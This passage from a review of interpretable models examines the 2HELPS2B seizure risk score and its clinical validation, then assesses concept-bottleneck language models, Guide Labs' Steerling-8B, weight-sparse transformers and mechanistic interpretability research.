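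A program called RiskSLIM chose the items and points. It searches for the most accurate logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability) with at most six items and whole-number weights. The published risks match

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. The limit on complexity cost little. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random patient with seizures scores higher than a random patient without them, was 0.819 for the score and 0.837 for a regression that used 21 variables and unrounded weights. This fits Rudin's argument about tables of meaningful columns, although the comparison did not include a network that reads the raw EEG.

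*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) then checked the score against the records of 2,111 other patients at six hospitals.

| Score | Predicted risk (%) | Had seizures, 2017 data (%) | Had seizures, 2020 data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 27 | 34 | 34 |
| 3 | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| 4 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
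| 5 or more | 88 | 84 | 93 |

The predictions were accurate, except that they were somewhat too low at a score of 2. The first hour of recording was enough to calculate a useful score. Of the patients who scored 0 in that hour and had not yet had a seizure, 3.1% had one later. The 2020 paper therefore recommends stopping the recording after one hour for a score of 0, after 12 hours for a score of 1, and after at least 24 hours for any higher score.

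2HELPS2B is more like a CBM with a weighted sum than like IP, because every patient gets the same six questions. More importantly, trained EEG readers answer the questions using standard definitions, whereas in both CBMs and IP a network answers them. The score therefore has no network whose answers could carry hidden information, and a doctor who doubts an answer can check the recording. Its success supports readable formulas but is little evidence of whether a network's answers deserve the same trust.

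### Effects on care

A validated score helps only if doctors act on it. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added 2HELPS2B and its recommended monitoring time to EEG reports at three campuses in Texas. They compared the two months before the change with the four months after.

| Score | Hours monitored before | Hours monitored after | Hours recommended |
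|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Doctors shortened monitoring but still monitored patients who scored 0 for far longer than recommended. Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction, which exactly matches the drop from December, when monitoring was longer than in the other earlier month, to February, when it was the shortest of the later months. Averaged over all the patients in the table, monitoring fell from 26.6 hours to 22.6, or 15%. There was no comparison group, so some of that drop could reflect a trend unrelated to the score.

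None of the 101 patients with scores of 0 to 2 had a seizure after the change, and Valaparla and colleagues take this as support for the score. The result looks too good, because at the rates in the validation study, more than ten of these patients should have had one. Perhaps they were unusually healthy, or some readers already knew about a seizure when they assigned the score. A seizure without outward signs after the machine was disconnected would also have gone unrecorded.

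The University of North Carolina introduced the score through a daily conversation between the intensive care doctor and the EEG specialist. In a 2025 VJNeurology interview, *The 2HELPS2B score*, the neurologist Clio Rubinos reports that monitoring became shorter only for patients who scored 0, and that the rate of detected seizures did not change significantly. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* describes a similar programme with 235 patients, 57% of whom scored 0. Monitoring time again fell significantly only in the low-risk group. Doctors detected fewer seizures among high-risk patients after the programme began, but there were too few such patients to tell whether this was chance.

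University publicity reports much larger benefits. Kingery's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* says that using the score for a year at two hospitals cut monitoring per patient by 63.6% and saved $6.1 million. The article describes no comparison group and gives no seizure counts. *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025), in Duke Today, from Rudin's university, also credits the score with saving lives.

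The claim about lives assumes that patients do better when more of them get continuous monitoring. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial in which researchers randomly assigned 364 patients to either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures and related patterns, but mortality after six months was similar. This is some evidence that shorter monitoring does not cause many deaths, but it also weakens the case that freeing machines for other patients saves many lives. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect in either direction, and it did not test 2HELPS2B.

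Doctors have also begun to try the score for other purposes. This is easy because anyone can calculate it by hand, but a score's readability does not show whether it is valid for a new use. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, a small retrospective study from October 2026, examined whether the score predicts which patients will wake up or die in hospital, and concluded that the findings do not justify using it alone for this.

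A trial of the score itself would randomly assign patients to monitoring guided by 2HELPS2B or to usual care, and compare deaths and disability as well as hours of EEG. If 3% of low-scoring patients came to serious harm under usual care, the trial would need more than 1,000 of them in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 5%. About 40% of patients in the validation study scored 0, so the hospitals would have to enrol more than 5,000 patients in all.

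## Language models built to be interpretable

The predictors described so far choose from a fixed set of labels, such as 200 bird species or the 20 animals in a guessing game. A general language model repeatedly picks the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The best choice can depend on grammar, tone, the rules of Python or the capital of Texas. Error-free answers about 312 attributes are enough to identify a bird species, but it is unclear whether any list of questions would be enough to predict text in general. This puts the sufficiency assumption behind Information Pursuit in doubt.

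Developers have responded by keeping a layer of named concepts and adding a second pathway for everything those concepts don't cover. What the second pathway carries largely determines how much a reader can learn from such a model.

### A concept layer beside unnamed neurons

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, began with text classification, where the labels are still fixed. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, scored how well each concept matched each text. They trained a concept layer to reproduce those scores and a sparse weighted sum to predict the class from the scores. On four datasets, the resulting model was 0.9 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned network.

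Sun and colleagues almost closed the gap with an extra step before training, which set a concept's target score to zero whenever the text and the concept belonged to different classes. Accuracy rose by about 3.6 points on average and slightly exceeded the black box's on two datasets.

This step uses the correct label to decide which concepts are present. A favourable review that complains about the prices gets a zero for "overpriced", because ChatGPT listed that concept under negative reviews. The score can then reflect a negative label as much as a complaint about price, much as majority votes made the bird attributes stand for species. One of the paper's experiments is consistent with this. Removing "overpriced" from the model changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as describing something as overpriced.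 In the other 564, the "overpriced" score had made the prediction negative without a clear complaint about price, although the separate model may have missed some complaints.

For text generation, Sun and colleagues adapted Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose language model. They placed a layer of named concept neurons beside a layer of unnamed ones, and a final linear layer summed their contributions to score each possible next token. The named concepts were only the datasets' class labels, so the unnamed neurons had to supply most of what makes text fluent.

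With this design, the model can learn to ignore the concept layer. Sun and colleagues countered this with adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier to recover the concept from the unnamed neurons, while pushing those neurons towards values that make the classifier assign equal probability to every concept. They discarded the classifier after training.

To test steering, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a separate language model predicts the text better.

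| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Steering success, with adversarial training (%) | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Steering success, without it (%) | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Perplexity, with adversarial training | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, without it | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

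Adversarial training clearly makes the concept neurons more effective, but it nearly doubled perplexity on film reviews. On Yelp reviews, perplexity was almost twice the ordinary model's. Sun and colleagues consider these differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can score around 500.

The steering results show that the concept neurons affect what the model writes, but not that a reader can see why it wrote a particular sentence. Knowing which of four topics a news article belongs to provides at most 2 bits of information about the article. The unnamed neurons supply nearly everything else, including the facts. Adversarial training removes only the concept information that a linear classifier can detect in the unnamed neurons, so a more complex classifier might still find the topic in them.

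The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts such hybrids as interpretable by design because changing a named component directly changes the output, and adds that they "trade partial structural fidelity for enhanced capability". With so few concepts, it seems more accurate to call the model controllable than transparent. Control can be useful even without transparency. In a chatbot with four named neurons, the neurons for harmless and harmful requests identified toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy, and setting the other two made the reply benign or toxic as intended 91% of the time.

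### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has tried to shrink the unnamed share by using far more concepts. Its model Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, like the model that Sun and colleagues adapted, but its concept layer was there from the start of training. It appears to be the largest language model built this way. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, academic text, mathematics and code, then on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. The main run took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors.

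No suitable list of concepts existed, so the team built one with language models. A model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. A clustering program grouped tags with similar meanings, and the team removed incoherent groups. The tagging model then named the remaining groups, and the team merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 named concepts, mostly topics but also tones of writing. A smaller network then marked which concepts occur in each of the 11 billion passages of training text.

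Steerling writes by filling in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens. Just before it scores the possible tokens for a position, a concept module splits the network's internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 101,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position. Each token's score is a linear function of h, so it splits exactly into one contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

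### What the exact breakdown explains

When the residual ε is present, the breakdown is exact because the module calculates ε as h − k − u, so the three parts add up to h whatever k and u contain. Random concept vectors would also give an exact breakdown, with a larger residual. The explanation is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts' names describe them accurately.

Madsen and colleagues measure the first condition with the concept module's share of a token's score:

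(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

where w is the vector that the model uses to score that token. The average share was 87.6% after the second stage of training and 89.3% after the team trained the model to follow instructions.

This figure combines named and discovered concepts, and it counts positive and negative contributions in full even when they cancel. If the named concepts contribute +10 to a token's score, the discovered ones −9 and the residual +1, the concept share is 95%, even though the concepts together add only +1, the same as the residual.

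Removing the residual is a more direct test, but the company's documents suggest different results. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In the technical report, Madsen and colleagues say they kept the residual because smaller trial models lost too much capability without it. Both could be true, since training a model without a residual might have a different effect from removing it after training, and the "several benchmarks" may exclude the tasks that need it most.

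The evidence that concepts match their names is also mixed. Steerling's average error in detecting named concepts is 0.002, but a detector that gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0023, because the annotating network assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a typical passage.

Guide Labs provides a better measure, an area under the curve of 96.2%. If a present concept outscored 96.2% of the absent ones in a single passage, about 1,280 absent concepts would still rank above it on average. Some of those may in fact be present but missed by the annotating network, but the model uses only the top 32.

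The team also tested whether the concepts make sense to people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of the passages assigned to each of 100 concepts. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable idea and 17% to be incoherent or noisy. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names slightly above names other people had written. These results support the concept list, but the word lists came from the annotated text, not from Steerling's own activity. For Steerling itself, a language model compared each concept's name with the tokens its vector promotes most and rated the matches 3.8 out of 5 on average.

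None of these measures tests for leakage. Madsen and colleagues recognise the risk, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution would be numerically correct, but its name would be incomplete. Early in training, they often replaced the model's concept scores with the labels, which limits leakage, but they had stopped doing so by the end of the second stage. Training on shuffled concept labels, which exposed leakage in image classifiers, would show how much leakage this design allows.

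The concepts' contributions enter the token scores, so one objection in a forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, is too strong. The post objects that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The more serious worry is that a concept may contribute to the scores but have a misleading label.

The discovered concepts provide weaker explanations than the named ones, since people can name them only post hoc, by examining what they respond to. Madsen and colleagues argue that their design gives every training run the same vocabulary for explanations. That is true of the 33,732 named concepts, but another run could learn different discovered ones.

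### Steering and its limits

If a concept's vector is part of the computation, adding more of it (steering) should make the model write about that concept. At first this worked poorly. After the main training run, a language model rated Steerling's output from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed a chosen concept and for quality. Over 72 concepts, steering averaged 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while putting the concept's name and description in the prompt averaged 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. Less common concepts did worst, and roughly a third never became active at any strength.

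Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model could not respond to such an addition because its training had never included one. They added short training phases in which they inserted concept vectors and taught the model to react to them. In a trial of the second training stage, these phases raised the first score only from 1.21 to 1.24, but raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14. After the full second stage, the scores were 1.25 and 1.06, and the combined score (their harmonic mean) was 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved on the earlier version. Including named concepts in the architecture therefore did not by itself give users good control over them.

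### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size, all trained with more computation. The averages cover seven benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
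| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

Steerling scored 6 points below the average of the other six models and 16 below the best. LLaDA, which also generates text by filling in blanks, scored 10 points higher than Steerling with about twice the compute.

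These gaps don't show how much performance is lost to interpretability, because the models also differ in training data and methods. Madsen and colleagues trace some of Steerling's weaknesses to decisions unrelated to concepts. They say they hid too many tokens late in the main run, which hurt the model's general knowledge, and included too little mathematics and code.

A better comparison comes from smaller models that the team trained with and without the concept module. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, describes a small constant performance gap between the two kinds of model and says both improve at the same rate. However, the fitted rates in the full report differ. Ten times the compute lowers the prediction error of ordinary left-to-right models by about 13% without the module and 15% with it, and that of models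 that fill in blanks by about 11% and 15%.

If these rates held, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. But Madsen and colleagues suggest that their progress looks faster because the module holds back the smallest models most. The concept list is the same size in every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million and only 4% in Steerling. The experiments are good evidence that the performance gap between interpretable and ordinary models does not grow over the range tested, but they stop well below 8 billion parameters and so don't show how large the gap is at that size.

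### Readable circuits without named concepts

OpenAI has tried to make the connections inside a model readable, leaving people to identify the concepts afterwards. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), its researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the connection weights are exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed the parts of the model that a particular task did not need and studied the circuit that remained.

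One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another detects which kind it is. An attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, carries the kind of mark forward, and the model outputs the matching one. A reader can follow the whole computation from input to output, which is not possible with Steerling or the bird classifiers.

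The drawbacks are much greater than Steerling's. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a milder design, in which individual neurons represent concepts sparsely. The experimenters chose neurons that responded selectively, then amplified them while the model continued a story from "Once upon a time". They left automatically naming the neurons to future work. In both designs, as with Steerling's discovered concepts, people have to work out what the units mean after training.

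### Reading ordinary models

The rival approach, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. For years its main difficulty was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

Researchers have mostly tried to separate these directions with sparse autoencoders, the tool that supplied the concepts for the image models of Stammer and colleagues. An autoencoder approximates the network's internal vector x as

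x ≈ Dz

where the columns of D are learned directions and z contains only a few non-zero numbers. If the approximation error is added back, the result is an exact breakdown of x, just like Steerling's. The difference is that Guide Labs trained the network and its concepts together and fixed a quarter of the names in advance.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that existing autoencoders fail to faithfully represent concepts arranged in a hierarchy. Its alternative uses matching pursuit, the greedy method behind the sparse-coding version of Information Pursuit, and recovers features that a single linear step misses. The paper concludes that researchers should first study how networks represent information and then choose methods that fit. Steerling's designers instead built in the assumption that concepts are directions whose contributions add up. Any useful features that don't fit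 this assumption may end up in the residual or spread across many discovered concepts.

In circuit tracing, Anthropic's researchers replaced part of a language model with sparser, more readable units and mapped how these units affected one another on a single prompt, rather than only describing the network's state at one point. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those units and activated ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

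Ordinary training seems to create some of the structure that Guide Labs set out to impose. In the Dallas result, researchers found units for Texas in a model that nobody had trained to contain them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* also lists evidence that ordinary networks represent concepts as directions, including lighting, arithmetic and the refusal of unsafe requests. These findings bear on one of the main arguments for interpretability by design, Madsen and colleagues' claim that in a model trained only for prediction, "the model's representations have no reason to be interpretable".

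There is still a case for interpretability by design. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starts produce different features, so what researchers find may depend partly on the tool. Someone also has to name each feature and check that the name fits.

### How the two approaches compare

Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 randomisation tests of saliency maps, later co-founded Guide Labs. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but "failed to deliver systems we can reliably steer and understand". Gao and colleagues are less dismissive, accepting that experiments on a model's internal components can explain its behaviour in particular cases, but they consider the results too detailed to combine into an account of the whole model.

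Interpreting ordinary models has a clear advantage in capability, because researchers can apply it to the strongest models without changing them. Steerling's scores are typical of much older models. Guide Labs' small-scale experiments suggest that a larger version could do much better, but until a developer builds one, anyone who needs to examine a leading model has to work with the network as it is.

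The two approaches also explain different parts of the computation. Steerling lists concept contributions for every token it writes, but only for the last step of the computation. The module that provides these contributions holds 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary, unreadable network holds the rest. If Steerling answered the question about Dallas, its explanation might show that a concept for Texas cities raised the score of "Austin", but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Circuit tracing can reveal that intermediate step, though only for some prompts and with an approximate copy of the network. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

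Steerling's strongest advantage is that its named concepts were defined before the model existed. Anyone can collect passages about Mediterranean cuisine and test whether the matching concept becomes active. Researchers usually name an autoencoder feature or a neuron only after seeing what activates it, so they need fresh examples to test the name fairly. They can also intervene on either kind of unit, as in the Dallas experiment. But Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders with random features do as well as trained ones on some intervention tests, so those tests need a random control, which would also be worth running on Steerling.

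Researchers could use the models from Guide Labs' scaling experiments to compare built-in concepts directly with concepts found after training. They could fit an autoencoder to the last layer of a model trained without the concept module, and name the autoencoder's features using the same annotated passages. They could then compare it with the matching concept model on detecting concepts in new text, steering, and accuracy without the residual. If the autoencoder did equally well, building in the concepts would have added little at the layer where Steerling uses them.
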